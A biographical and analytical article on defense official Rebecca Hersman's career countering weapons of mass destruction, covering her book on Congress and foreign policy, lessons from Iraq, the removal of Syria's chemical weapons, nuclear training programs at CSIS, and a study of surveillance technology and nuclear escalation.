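# Rebecca Hersman: a career in countering weapons of mass destruction, from Congress to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency

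## Early career in Congress and the Pentagon, and a book on how they make foreign policy

Rebecca Hersman is an American defense official and researcher who has worked on countering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for most of her career. She has been a congressional staffer, a Pentagon official, a research fellow at a military university and the head of a think tank program. From April 2022 to January 2025 she directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which carries out much of the Pentagon's technical and operational work against these weapons. She is now a senior research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group.

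| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| Dates unpublished, probably before 1993 | Professional staff, House Armed Services Committee |
| 1993–1997 | Special assistant to the undersecretary of defense for policy |
| From 1997 | International affairs fellow, Council on Foreign Relations; guest scholar, Brookings Institution |
| 1998–2009 | National Defense University |
| 2009–2015 | Deputy assistant secretary of defense for countering weapons of mass destruction |
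| 2015–2022 | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) |
| 2022–2025 | Director, DTRA |
| Since leaving DTRA | GovAI |

Most of these dates come from two official biographies, the Department of War's *Rebecca Hersman* (the name the Department of Defense now uses) and the National Defense University's *Rebecca Hersman*. Both also list a bachelor's degree from Duke University and a master's in Arab studies from Georgetown. They list her as a senior research fellow at the National Defense University from 1998, but in 2000 her publisher described her as a consultant to the university's Center for Counterproliferation Research. Her title there probably changed over time.

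### Who does what

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. "Countering WMD" is the Pentagon's term for its work to prevent the spread and use of these weapons, reduce existing stocks and respond to an attack.

Congress authorizes and funds this work in separate bills. The House and Senate armed services committees write an annual defense authorization act, which creates programs and sets their spending levels, and the appropriations committees provide the money. Inside the Pentagon, the office of the undersecretary of defense for policy sets the direction, and DTRA does much of the work. Eric Edelman was undersecretary from 2005 to 2009, and his responsibilities included war plans, nuclear and arms control policy, counterproliferation and arms sales, according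 to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Eric S. Edelman*. According to a Department of War account, the policy office leads an effort to rank WMD threats and issue guidance that the rest of the department can use to organize its operations and investments.

The Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program is a good example. It began after the Soviet collapse, and under it the Pentagon funds and helps with work to secure or destroy weapons and materials in partner countries. Congress sets the budget and legal limits, the policy office chooses countries and priorities, and DTRA manages the projects and contractors. Congress also reviews how the arrangement is working, as a House Armed Services subcommittee did in a hearing on May 4, 2021. *Reviewing Department of Defense Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (House Armed Services Committee, 2022) is the transcript of that hearing.

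Hersman has worked in all three places, apparently starting with the committee. Professional staff members work for the whole committee, not for one member of Congress. They review the Pentagon's budget request, prepare hearings, draft parts of the authorization bill and negotiate its wording with the Senate and the Pentagon. Government Executive (1999) described a House Armed Services staff that took pride in an older habit of putting "professionalism before party" to get a bill out every year. That bill covered half of federal discretionary spending.

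There is no public record of what Hersman did on that staff. Her official biographies name the post but do not give its years or the subjects she worked on. They list her jobs in reverse chronological order with this one last, which is the only reason to date it before 1993.

Her next job, at the Pentagon, is better documented. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Plum Book* (1996), a government directory of policy and supporting posts, lists "Rebecca K. Hersman" as a special assistant in the office of Walter Slocombe, then undersecretary for policy. It also lists Ashton Carter, a future secretary of defense, as an assistant secretary under Slocombe, with one deputy for threat reduction policy, another for counterproliferation policy, and a director for the CTR office. So Hersman was close to the people who were building the Pentagon's post-Cold War policy on WMD. It is unclear how much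 of their work she handled, since a special assistant does whatever the boss needs. In 2009 she took a post much like the counterproliferation one, and she testified to Congress in that role in 2014.

### *Friends and Foes*

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published Hersman's *Friends and Foes* (2000) in June of that year. The 142-page book is subtitled "How Congress and the President Really Make Foreign Policy". Its opening chapter, available online as Brookings' *Introduction* (2016), contains the core of the argument.

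Hersman complained that scholars and journalists judge the relationship between Congress and the executive branch by its big public fights, such as the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. She called these fights "waves" and the branches' daily work on routine issues the "ocean", where she held that most foreign policy takes shape. Some of these routine issues never reach the news but still damage relations with an ally. Others become public fights only because somebody mishandled them early on. Even the famous fights drop out of the headlines for months at a time and are left to the few people who were already working on them.

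Much of this business happens through what she called the informal universe of phone calls, letters, press statements, unwritten understandings and a senator's power to delay action. An administration may sound out a hostile senator before it proposes anything, and change the proposal as a result. If there is a vote, it may only confirm a bargain the parties have already made.

Hersman argued that influence in this system belonged to the *issue leader*, any member of Congress with the "personal drive and interest to champion an issue". Chairing a committee helps but is not essential, provided the member knows how to use informal and procedural powers. She thought issue leaders were becoming more important in the 1990s because reforms had weakened committee chairs and the end of the Cold War had made it seem less risky for members to act on their own in foreign policy. Voters cared little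 about the subject, so few members worked on it, and those who did had more freedom. The line between foreign and domestic issues had also blurred, so members could now pursue foreign policy from the banking or judiciary committees.

Issue leaders work within what Hersman calls an *issue cluster*, a group of collaborators from Congress, the executive branch and outside organizations who push for the same policy on a particular issue. Members share information and warn each other about opponents' plans. The executive-branch members matter a great deal because an official who is losing an argument inside the administration can take it to a sympathetic office in Congress. The issue leader there gains inside knowledge and an advocate within the bureaucracy. Opponents have their own cluster, so an apparent conflict between Congress and the president is often a conflict between two clusters that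 each include people from both branches.

In Mooch Book Reviews' *Friends & Foes* (2023), a blogger who works on Defense Department issues gives an everyday example. The blogger has several reasons to contact the State Department on any given day, but on one issue always contacts the same person, who shares the blogger's view, although others there might have the same information. The blogger thinks links across organizations distinguish a cluster from an ordinary interest group, whose members simply agree with each other.

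### Frigates, sanctions and a treaty

Hersman tested the idea on three cases from the mid-1990s, giving each a chapter in *Friends and Foes*. Public attention to them ranged from almost none to front-page coverage.

The quietest case concerned the transfer of three US Navy frigates to Turkey. Individual members of Congress and informal agreements drove that dispute, largely outside the legislative process, and it never became a public clash between the branches. The Pakistan case did require legislation. The administration wanted to loosen sanctions that the United States had imposed over Pakistan's nuclear program, through an amendment by Senator Hank Brown. The issue drew a fairly prominent vote and a good deal of press coverage toward the end, but for most of the time it was handled by foreign policy professionals who, in Hersman's account, cared more about the issue than about party or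 institution.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the hardest test, because it was a wave by any standard. The treaty bars the countries that ratify it from producing or stockpiling chemical weapons. It was negotiated under two Republican presidents, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, but President Clinton had to get it through the Senate. That required two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if everyone voted.

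In 1995 Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted Clinton to fold several independent agencies into the State Department, and he held up treaties and ambassadors' nominations in the meantime. According to press headlines collected by the Federation of American Scientists, the chemical weapons treaty was apparently "on hold" on September 10, and Helms had agreed to move ahead on the nominations by September 30.

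The Senate eventually scheduled a vote for September 1996, during the presidential campaign. The White House expected an easy win until Bob Dole, the Republican candidate, came out against the treaty. Opposition then grew so fast that Clinton asked the majority leader, Trent Lott, to pull the treaty from the floor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House Shelves Vote on Chemical Arms*. Senators disagreed about what had gone wrong. Claiborne Pell, a Democratic supporter, described a "barrage of criticism", some of it from people who simply wanted to kill the treaty, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record as *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996). An opponent later told the Senate that the White House had lacked the 67 votes because it refused even reasonable changes, according to the Congressional Record.

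By April 1997 the administration had made concessions, and supporters and critics had worked out 28 conditions and clarifications to accompany the Senate's approval. The White House also recruited retired generals, including Colin Powell. On April 23, Dole endorsed the treaty at the White House, crediting the 28 clarifications. Lott came out in support the next day. The Spokesman-Review reported that he did so because of a letter that morning in which Clinton promised to withdraw from the treaty if other countries misinterpreted its language. According to the Congressional Record, a Senate supporter thought such a letter was unprecedented for an arms control treaty.

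The treaty passed that evening, 74 to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997).

Much of this fits Hersman's account. The decisive bargaining took place between the two scheduled votes and ended with a letter that had no force of law. Both sides also looked like clusters. On the eve of the vote, Thomas Moore complained in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) of pressure from the administration and its "allies and surrogates in the arms control community". Moore was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that was helping senators who opposed the treaty. The administration had warned that the treaty would take effect on April 29 with or without the United States, and the Heritage Foundation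 countered that the deadline was artificial because the country could ratify at any later time.

Other parts fit the book's argument less well. The treaty failed in 1996 because of the presidential campaign, which was ordinary party politics, and every vote against it in 1997 was Republican. Helms's role also fits poorly with the book's view that committee chairs were no longer powerful, although he could only delay the treaty.

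### How well the argument holds up

The publisher presented the book as a challenge to the common belief that a president gets more done when the same party controls Congress. The three cases are an odd basis for that claim because they come from the mid-1990s, and from January 1995 Clinton, a Democrat, faced a Republican Congress. They can show cooperation across party lines under divided government, but there are no comparable cases under one-party control. The treaty's earlier history supports Hersman somewhat, since Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993 and the Democratic majority of 1994 never brought it to a vote.

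The Brookings introduction concedes a more basic problem with the evidence. Informal influence leaves few documents and does not lend itself to statistics. People who share information across the branches can lose their sources or face punishment at work if anyone finds out. Hersman therefore relied on anecdotes and descriptive cases, and withheld most of the names. Mooch Book Reviews regretted this and the book's near-academic style, mainly because they made for duller reading. It matters more that outsiders cannot check the stories. Hersman worked in the Pentagon's policy office for most of the period, so she saw such dealings up close, but from one side.

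Later research has examined the same questions with data that others can inspect. The political scientist Jordan Tama, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Why Foreign Policy Is Still Bipartisan*, found that despite growing polarization, many votes in Congress, especially on foreign policy, still draw support from both parties. His finding agrees with Hersman's view that loyalties cut across party lines, though he counted votes, which she thought least informative.

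*All Talk, No Action?* (Gawehns 2025) takes up Hersman's other question, why some members of Congress work on foreign policy when it offers so little they can deliver to their constituents. Gawehns argues that this depends on whether the member's party is out of power and on the member's ideology and constituents. Hersman had attributed it mostly to personal drive. If Gawehns is right, party matters more in producing issue leaders than Hersman allowed.

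## Eliminating weapons programs: from research on Iraq to Pentagon policy on Syria

At the National Defense University, Hersman studied WMD elimination, a job the Pentagon had barely planned for. Elimination means finding, securing and destroying a hostile state's or group's weapons programs, and making sure nobody rebuilds them. In late 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked the university's WMD center to draw lessons for such operations. The center held workshops and a classified conference with people who had experience of them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Hersman (2004) published the full results in *Eliminating Adversary WMD* that December. Two months earlier, she had published a shorter version with Todd Koca, a former research assistant at the center.

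The shorter version, by Hersman and Koca, in *Eliminating Adversary WMD*, divides elimination into three tasks:

- **Exploitation:** locating and securing the weapons, materials, equipment and people in a program, working out what each part does, and collecting forensic evidence.
- **Destruction and disposition:** destroying, dismantling or removing the weapons and equipment, safely and in a way that others can verify.
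- **Monitoring and redirection:** inspecting whatever is left, and converting plants that could serve either civilian or military purposes, so that the program cannot restart.

The Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program also does much of this work, but with partners who have agreed to it. Elimination involves the weapons of an enemy or likely enemy. Troops may have to do it during a war, and they are unlikely to get an honest inventory.

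### What went wrong in Iraq

The Pentagon began designing a force to eliminate Iraq's weapons programs only in late 2002. It gave command to an artillery brigade whose heavy equipment was stuck on ships off Turkey, and renamed it the 75th Exploitation Task Force. Site assessment teams of fewer than a dozen people would travel with the advancing troops and make the first inspection of suspected sites. Three larger mobile teams would follow to confirm the findings. The brigade could not bring these units together for training until early 2003, and the war began in March. Late that month, DTRA set up another task force to disable and dispose of whatever was found.

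The intelligence led the search teams in Iraq to one empty site after another. Their detectors, designed to protect troops rather than identify chemicals in the field, gave false alarms at what Hersman and Koca called an "alarming rate". The teams had prepared mainly for chemical weapons but had to deal much more with radiological material, none of it weapons-grade. Most lacked training in searching documents and computers or developing human sources, which became the main work once the sites proved empty. They also depended for transport and guards on units that were busy fighting the war.

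Looting made all of this worse. In April 2003, looters broke into Tuwaitha, a nuclear research complex south of Baghdad where international inspectors had kept uranium under seal. Some local people emptied barrels of uranium compounds and used the barrels to store water. The search also slowed as the task force handed over to a new organization, the Iraq Survey Group. The handover began in late April, but by most accounts the new group was not fully working until midsummer. In the meantime, looters and others stripped or wrecked many sites, along with much of the evidence about Iraq's past programs.

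Hersman and Koca credited the improvised units with operating safely and adapting quickly. They blamed the lack of plans, doctrine and training, and warned against three "wrong lessons" that readers might take from the episode.

Hersman and Koca did not see Iraq as an exception, and expected the United States to face elimination missions nearly as often as it fought wars. They also disagreed that bad intelligence explained all the problems in Iraq, since better intelligence would not have supplied trucks, guards or a working chain of command. They thought forces should be able to work without good intelligence. Nor did they think the job belonged only to civilians or international bodies. They accepted that other agencies might sometimes lead, but argued that in a war the military would reach the weapons first and could not leave them there until the fighting stopped.

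Their point about intelligence is right but understates how unusual a test Iraq was, because the task force was looking for stockpiles that did not exist. In a special issue of the Nonproliferation Review (2016), Charles Duelfer, who succeeded David Kay as head of the Iraq Survey Group, called the prewar assessments "grossly wrong." In the same issue, Rolf Ekéus, who had run the UN inspections of the 1990s, wrote that they had found and eliminated most of Iraq's programs. His account counts against the argument that the work should not be left to international bodies, although the inspectors had years to do it and the backing of a ceasefire that Iraq had accepted.

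Hersman and Koca made eight recommendations, most of which depend on a permanent organization. They wanted a peacetime headquarters led by a general, with staff from all the services and close links to civilian agencies, preferably inside one of the military's major commands. The headquarters would write the doctrine, run exercises and arrange in advance for units to be available in a crisis. Hersman and Koca also wanted the Pentagon to include elimination in its war plans and budgets, because they thought it would not exist as a military mission otherwise.

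They also told planners to "target programs, not places". The teams in Iraq had worked through a list of sites. But a weapons program also includes scientists, records, suppliers and ordinary-looking factories, and a country can keep the ability to make weapons quickly without storing any. Hersman and Koca therefore wanted teams to give people and documents as much attention as buildings.

### The policy post and the new headquarters

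In 2009 Hersman became deputy assistant secretary of defense for countering WMD, which gave her some influence over whether any of this happened. *Statement of Rebecca K.C. Hersman* (Hersman, 2014), her testimony to a Senate subcommittee on April 1, 2014, describes her duties. She set policy for protecting American and allied forces against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. She also represented the Pentagon on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons, and the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which 102 states had by then agreed to help stop illicit shipments of weapons and related materials.

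Her office wrote the policy for CTR, and DTRA carried it out under its director, Kenneth Myers. The program was moving away from its origins in those years. In December 2011 the defense secretary approved its anti-smuggling work in Southeast Asia, and a similar decision later allowed work in the Middle East. The agreement that covered most of its work in Russia expired in June 2013. In the 2015 budget request, $256.8 million of the $365.1 million was for biological work, such as securing collections of dangerous pathogens and helping countries detect outbreaks.

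The elimination headquarters had a more difficult history. Kristofer Hopkins, an Army lieutenant colonel, reconstructed it from documents and 16 interviews, most of them anonymous, in *The History of the Standing Joint Force Headquarters for Elimination (SJFHQ-E)* (2014). He writes that the Pentagon's 2006 defense review called for a deployable headquarters for the mission. The job went to an Army command that already handled chemical and explosive hazards, with a 30-person team from the other services to help. In March 2009 its commander declared it fully ready after an exercise in South Korea. It was still short of people, and nobody ever approved the plan to add 363 more in a crisis.

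Late that year Hersman asked the Army command what problems it saw with the arrangement. The command replied to her without going through the Army's leadership. Army staff took this as an attempt by the policy office to get criticism of the project, and Hopkins lists their resentment among the reasons the Army later refused to give up control of the command, so Hersman's request seems to have backfired. This part of the story rests largely on one anonymous interview, but it is the clearest picture of her working on the idea from inside the Pentagon.

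The 2010 defense review then ordered a standing headquarters. Planners offered Strategic Command, the military command responsible for countering WMD, options of about 30, 100, or 350 people, and recommended more than the minimum. The command's leaders chose 30, created the headquarters mostly by renaming the existing team, and activated it in February 2012.

On paper, the headquarters was close to what Hersman had asked for in 2004. It was permanent, led by a general, and part of a major command. The general, Lucas Polakowski, told the American Forces Press Service that it would probably never have as many as 100 members (*New Standing Headquarters Focuses on WMD Elimination*, 2013). In September 2013 it had 22. Hopkins compared this with the organizations in Iraq, which struggled even with 1,000 to 1,500 people, and concluded that the headquarters could not run an elimination mission. Its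 resemblance to Hersman's proposal does not prove that she was responsible for it, since everyone involved was reacting to the same experience in Iraq. The headquarters lost the elimination role in 2018.

### Syria's chemical weapons

The biggest elimination job of Hersman's time in office was in Syria, which had a large chemical arsenal and, from 2011, a civil war. The Pentagon started preparing well before a deal seemed possible. According to Philipp Bleek and Nicholas Kramer in the Nonproliferation Review, an interagency effort centered in the Defense Department laid the diplomatic, technical and procedural groundwork over the year before August 2013.

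Hersman told the Senate that CTR, newly cleared to work in the Middle East, had helped Iraq, Jordan, Turkey and Lebanon prepare for chemical weapons crossing their borders or being used nearby. The Pentagon also paid for the development of the Field Deployable Hydrolysis System, which could destroy large quantities of liquid chemical agent and which crews could move to wherever the chemicals were. Engineers built it in about five months according to the Department of Defense (2018), or six according to one of the officials in charge.

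On August 21, 2013, the Syrian government attacked Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, with the nerve agent sarin. The United States threatened to strike. On September 14 it instead agreed with Russia on a framework for removing Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UN Security Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, turned the framework into binding demands and a timetable.

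No country was willing to have the most dangerous chemicals destroyed on its soil, and destroying them in a war zone was too dangerous. The United States therefore put two hydrolysis units on a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*. Danish and Norwegian ships, with support from Britain, Finland, Russia and China, would carry the chemicals out of Syria.

When Hersman testified in April 2014, almost half of the chemicals had left the country, a pace she admitted was "slower than desired". CTR had set aside about $160 million to cover most of the work of preparing, using and later decommissioning the *Cape Ray*, as well as equipment for the UN and OPCW team that was getting the chemicals out of Syria. She said the program could move the money because Congress let it spend each year's funds over three years and had suspended a spending cap, and because its costs in Russia happened to be falling. The shift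 might have been impossible in any earlier year, she said.

The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, and in early July the *Cape Ray* loaded its share, about 600 metric tons, at an Italian port. Nearly all of it was a main ingredient of sarin, and the rest was mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs. The crew broke the chemicals down by hydrolysis, mixing them in a sealed reactor with water and reagents such as sodium hydroxide. This produced a caustic liquid, still hazardous but useless as a weapon, which the ship carried to Finland and Germany for treatment as industrial waste. The hydrolysis took 42 days, according to the Department of Defense, and ended in mid-August. Commercial and government plants in several countries handled most of the rest of Syria's declared stock of about 1,300 tons.

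### Who did the work

The House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2015 Budget Request for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (2014), the transcript of a hearing held a week after Hersman's Senate testimony, helps show who did what in the operation. Andrew Weber, the assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, credited Myers, Carmen Spencer and others with leading the scientists and engineers who developed the hydrolysis units. Spencer ran the Pentagon's office for buying chemical and biological defense equipment. Myers said DTRA had developed the technology with Spencer's team at Edgewood, an Army site in Maryland, and had helped plan every part of the operation. Army civilians ran the equipment at sea.

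Hersman worked on policy. Her office set the rules and priorities for the program that paid for most of the American effort, and she explained the spending to Congress. Without legal authority and a budget, the machine could not have left Maryland. But she shared this work with others. The secretaries of defense and state decided to extend CTR to new regions, and diplomats negotiated the framework with Russia.

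Libya was a smaller case with a similar division of labor. After rebels overthrew Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, the new government found chemical munitions that the old one had never declared. Hersman testified that CTR provided $52 million for training, security, equipment and help with destruction. Germany also contributed. Libya announced in January 2014 that it had finished. Libyans seem to have destroyed the weapons with American and German help, although Myers told the House that "we destroyed" 517 artillery rounds, eight bombs and 45 launch tubes. An article by Patrick Terrell and two colleagues in the Nonproliferation Review describes a mission in which the United States had to help without any personnel on the ground, and Weber spoke of meeting dozens of Libyan workers at the site and in Tripoli.

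The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 also happened during Hersman's time in office. According to DVIDS's *SCC-WMD to celebrate 8th anniversary*, DTRA and a partner center at Strategic Command supported the American relief operation in Japan. This was mainly technical support from the operating agencies. Hersman describes her post in terms of attacks, so a reactor accident was only marginally within its scope.

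### How Syria compared with the 2004 advice

Some of Hersman and Koca's advice worked. They had urged planners to prepare early, expect surprises and invest in technology for neutralizing agents. The hydrolysis units existed because officials did so before they knew where they would use them. The operation also supported the warning against the Pentagon acting alone.

But Syria differed from the missions the 2004 papers had mainly described. President Bashar al-Assad's government was hostile and under threat of attack, yet it stayed in power and gave up its stockpile by agreement. The standing headquarters existed to help American task forces in hostile territory, but the United States had no task force in Syria. The *Cape Ray* needed chemists, sailors and money. Hersman had expected the main difficulty to be fighting and searching at the same time, but in Syria it was getting the truth from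 a government still in power.

She seems to have adjusted her view. In "Strategic Challenges to WMD Elimination", her article for the 2016 special issue, Hersman wrote that elimination operations depend heavily on circumstances and resist standard solutions. She argued that governments needed both military and nonmilitary approaches, which she did not see as rival ideologies. Four years after the Pentagon had opened its standing headquarters, the issue's editors still found the same basic gap Hersman had identified 12 years before their issue. Few permanent bodies had money and responsibility for elimination, and none existed to plan before a crisis.

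### What Syria kept

The main objection to calling Syria a success is that its declaration was incomplete. Assad's government had itself declared everything the *Cape Ray* destroyed. OPCW inspectors spent the next decade asking about gaps and contradictions in the declaration and never judged it accurate and complete.

Chemical attacks also continued. Many involved chlorine, a common industrial chemical that no removal operation could have kept out of Syria. But sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government. The investigators found that the sarin's chemical traces matched the ingredient from Syria's stockpile, so the government had either hidden some of that ingredient or made more. OPCW investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for other attacks, including a chlorine attack in Douma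 in 2018 that killed 43 people.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW reported that Syria might have more than 100 sites connected with chemical weapons beyond the couple of dozen that Assad had declared. Until inspectors have visited them, nobody can say how many held weapons and how many held only paperwork or nothing.

The operation was still worth doing. It removed about 1,300 tons of chemicals from a country where the Islamic State, which later used mustard agent of its own, was about to seize large areas. But Hersman's statement in April 2014 that Syria's chemical weapons *program* was "on the path to elimination" was too optimistic. By her own 2004 definition, a program includes the people, the know-how and the means to start again. Removing the declared stock left the work of exploitation and monitoring unfinished, and inspectors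 could not finish it against the Syrian government's wishes.

Hersman returned to the problem after leaving the Pentagon. *Restoring Restraint*, which she wrote with William Pittinos for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in 2018, shifted the focus from removing weapons to holding the people who use them accountable. Syria was only part of the reason for this shift. The Islamic State had used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, North Korean agents had killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent at a Malaysian airport in 2017, and Russian agents had poisoned a former spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Hersman and Pittinos feared that repeated use with little punishment would weaken the restraint most countries had shown. They wanted governments to identify those responsible for attacks and punish them.

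Governments made more progress in assigning blame for chemical attacks in Syria than in punishing them. In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint investigation that had blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW itself name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, and it used that authority to assign responsibility for Douma. But the OPCW cannot punish anyone, and while Assad ruled, Russia could block any penalty in the Security Council. That left sanctions and prosecutions by individual countries, and occasional military strikes such as those by the United States, Britain and France after Douma.

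## Training nuclear experts and studying escalation at CSIS

Hersman and Koca had blamed poor training for much of the trouble in Iraq. In 2008 the WMD center at the National Defense University began a training program for officials and officers still some years from senior posts. According to the National Defense University's *Program for Emerging Leaders*, the aim was to build a network of people across government who would already trust each other when a WMD problem came up. CSIS (2015), announcing a later appointment, credited Hersman with founding and directing the program. She left for the Pentagon in 2009, so she probably ran it for only about a year.

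Under rules the National Defense University published for 2022, applicants to the program had to be full-time federal employees in the middle civilian grades, or officers at about the rank of captain or major. They needed a secret clearance but no background in WMD. Members kept their jobs and completed 90 hours of activities over three years, starting with a week of meetings at places such as the State Department and the Pentagon. Each spring all the current classes met for a two-day symposium on one subject, such as chemical weapons use. Members also visited nuclear laboratories, the FBI and DTRA.

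The Office of the Secretary of Defense stopped paying for new classes from fiscal year 2023. The university's foundation paid for the existing classes to finish by the end of fiscal 2024.

### The Project on Nuclear Issues

CSIS launched the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) in 2003 to train younger nuclear experts and host debate on nuclear policy. It focuses on nuclear weapons and accepts people from inside and outside government. When Hersman took over in April 2015, its two main programs were the Nuclear Scholars Initiative and a series of conferences.

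The scholars are graduate students and young professionals. Near the end of Hersman's time at CSIS, they applied with a research proposal, a recommendation and a résumé, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Class of 2022 Applications*. Those admitted came to Washington one day a month for six months to discuss nuclear policy with senior officials and experts, and worked on a research paper. Hersman told supporters in a 2019 letter published by CSIS that that year's class had 30 members from government, the military, the national laboratories, companies, nonprofits and universities.

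People early in their careers present their research at the conferences, which are often held at places that do nuclear work. In 2019 PONI planned a half-day meeting on arms control at CSIS and conferences at Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Scoville Fellowship's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* puts the totals since 2003 at 60 conferences, more than 700 presentations and 294 scholars. Those numbers cover PONI's whole history, not just Hersman's seven years there.

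PONI publishes some of the papers each year. The 2019 volume, *On the Horizon*, has 17 papers by people from the 2018 class and the conferences. One, by Zachary Hadfield, took up a problem from Hersman's own research. American troops in Iraq had struggled to manage more than 1,400 abandoned radioactive sources during the fighting, and Hadfield drew lessons for later wars. Ari Kattan considered what would happen if new sensors let states track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Jennifer Buxe Rogers explored whether a single remote center could control all of America's land-based nuclear missiles.

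The volume acknowledges support from the Defense Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration and DTRA, which Hersman would later run. PONI's young authors were therefore assessing the policies of agencies that backed the program. PONI still published dissent, including John Maslin's argument in the same volume that the United States did not need another site for its missile defense interceptors.

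Hersman did not invent these volumes, as the 2016 class's papers had come out in 2017 under an older title. In her letter, she writes that PONI had "continued tweaking" the scholars program and the conferences. The clearest addition in her time is the Mid-Career Cadre, which began in 2017 for people further along in their careers. All three still exist. The eighth volume of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025) has 20 papers by that year's scholars, which members of the cadre helped review. PONI now also runs a nine-month fellowship for congressional staff, and the scholars' monthly meetings last two days.

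The results of this training are harder to judge. The 2025 volume says that many former scholars still work and play key roles in the nuclear field, but it gives no figures.

According to the Department of War, Hersman also co-chaired CSIS's dialogues on nuclear issues among NATO's three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France.

### Can there be too much information in a crisis?

Several of the 2019 scholars joined a research project on new technology and nuclear risk. The project led to CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), by Hersman, Reja Younis, Bryce Farabaugh, Bethany Goldblum and Andrew Reddie. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, funded the two-year study by PONI and a nuclear policy group at the University of California, Berkeley.

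The study is about escalation, in which a crisis or conflict grows in intensity or scope, up to the use of nuclear weapons. Experts had long assumed that better information makes escalation less likely, because leaders who can tell a real attack from a false alarm have less reason to panic and fire first. Hersman's team thought the effect depended on how a country gets the information.

During the Cold War, the United States watched for nuclear attack with satellites and radars in places like Greenland. These systems stayed outside enemy territory and mostly served only nuclear missions, so an enemy had little reason to fear them or to attack them in a conventional war. According to the booklet *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the separation between nuclear and conventional systems began to break down around 1990, as conventional forces came to depend on nuclear warning and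 communications systems. Newer sensors often serve both kinds of mission, and some have to enter enemy territory or computer networks to work.

In the chapter *Risk Factors of Situational Awareness Technology and Strategic Stability*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues set out eight features that can make a surveillance technology destabilizing:

| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Lets a state anticipate an opponent's actions | AI software that spots unusual patterns of behavior |
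| Preemptive | Lets a state act before the opponent can finish | Sensors that detect mobile missiles moving before launch |
| Action-enabling | Creates new military options | A drone that supplies a target's location in real time |
| Intrusive | Has to enter enemy territory, airspace or networks | An underwater drone in enemy waters |
| Destructive | Can damage or disable an enemy system | A cyber tool that reads an enemy's messages and alters them |
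| Clandestine | Is valuable while secret and a serious liability if found | Sensors hidden on enemy soil |
| Vulnerable | Is open to blocking or attack by the enemy | A drone within range of air defenses |
| Dual-use | Serves both conventional and nuclear missions | A satellite that carries both kinds of communications |

The team applied this list to 28 technologies and named the main risks of each. For example, it labeled AI software for analyzing intelligence as predictive and vulnerable. But the features are matters of degree, with no scores or cutoffs, and every technology had at least one. The list is useful for identifying how a system might cause trouble, but much less useful for judging how likely that is.

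One of the team's examples shows how trying to learn more about a crisis can change it. State A flies a large surveillance drone over State B, which may treat the intrusive flight as an act of war or as preparation for an attack. If the drone finds State B's missiles, State A may be tempted to strike before State B can use or move them. The drone is also an easy target, and if State B shoots it down, State A has to publicly accept the loss or retaliate.

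Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone that it said had entered its airspace, a claim American officials disputed. *Pathways to Escalation*, another chapter of the study, recounts that the United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites and that the president called them off at the last minute.

### What the players did

Real crises of this kind are rare, so PONI ran eight tabletop exercises in 2019 with nearly 150 people, from young researchers to former senior officials. In one scenario, China pressured Taiwan while American ships and satellites in the area malfunctioned. In the other, North Korea had taken 50 South Korean marines hostage and seized a ridge inside South Korea. A technical team proposed ways to gather information, and a policy team, playing senior officials from across the government, voted on each proposal.

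The Project on Nuclear Issues' *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* reports that the policy players were far more cautious than the technical players expected. They approved drone flights about 60 percent of the time in both scenarios, always with limits on where the drones could go. In the China scenario, they approved stationary nets of underwater drones every time but roaming underwater drones only a third of the time. The roaming drones were more intrusive but would have collected more useful information. The policy players worried more about aircraft than about submersibles, partly because a shootdown would be public and might force the United States to respond. They approved AI analysis software eight times out of nine, on conditions such as testing it before the crisis.

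These percentages come from a handful of votes, and PONI said it had not designed the exercises to produce replicable data. All the players also made decisions for the United States, so the exercises could not show how leaders in Beijing or Pyongyang would interpret an American drone flight.

Even so, the results complicate the study's main worry, because intrusive technology is less likely to cause escalation if officials hold it back in a nuclear crisis. The team admitted that it had not fully expected this result. In *The Way Ahead*, the study's last chapter, Hersman and her colleagues replied that caution has its own dangers, because leaders who refuse to use the technology may miss an attack or misjudge the other side. This is a fair point, but it makes the argument hard to test, since both using the technology and not using it can count as risks.

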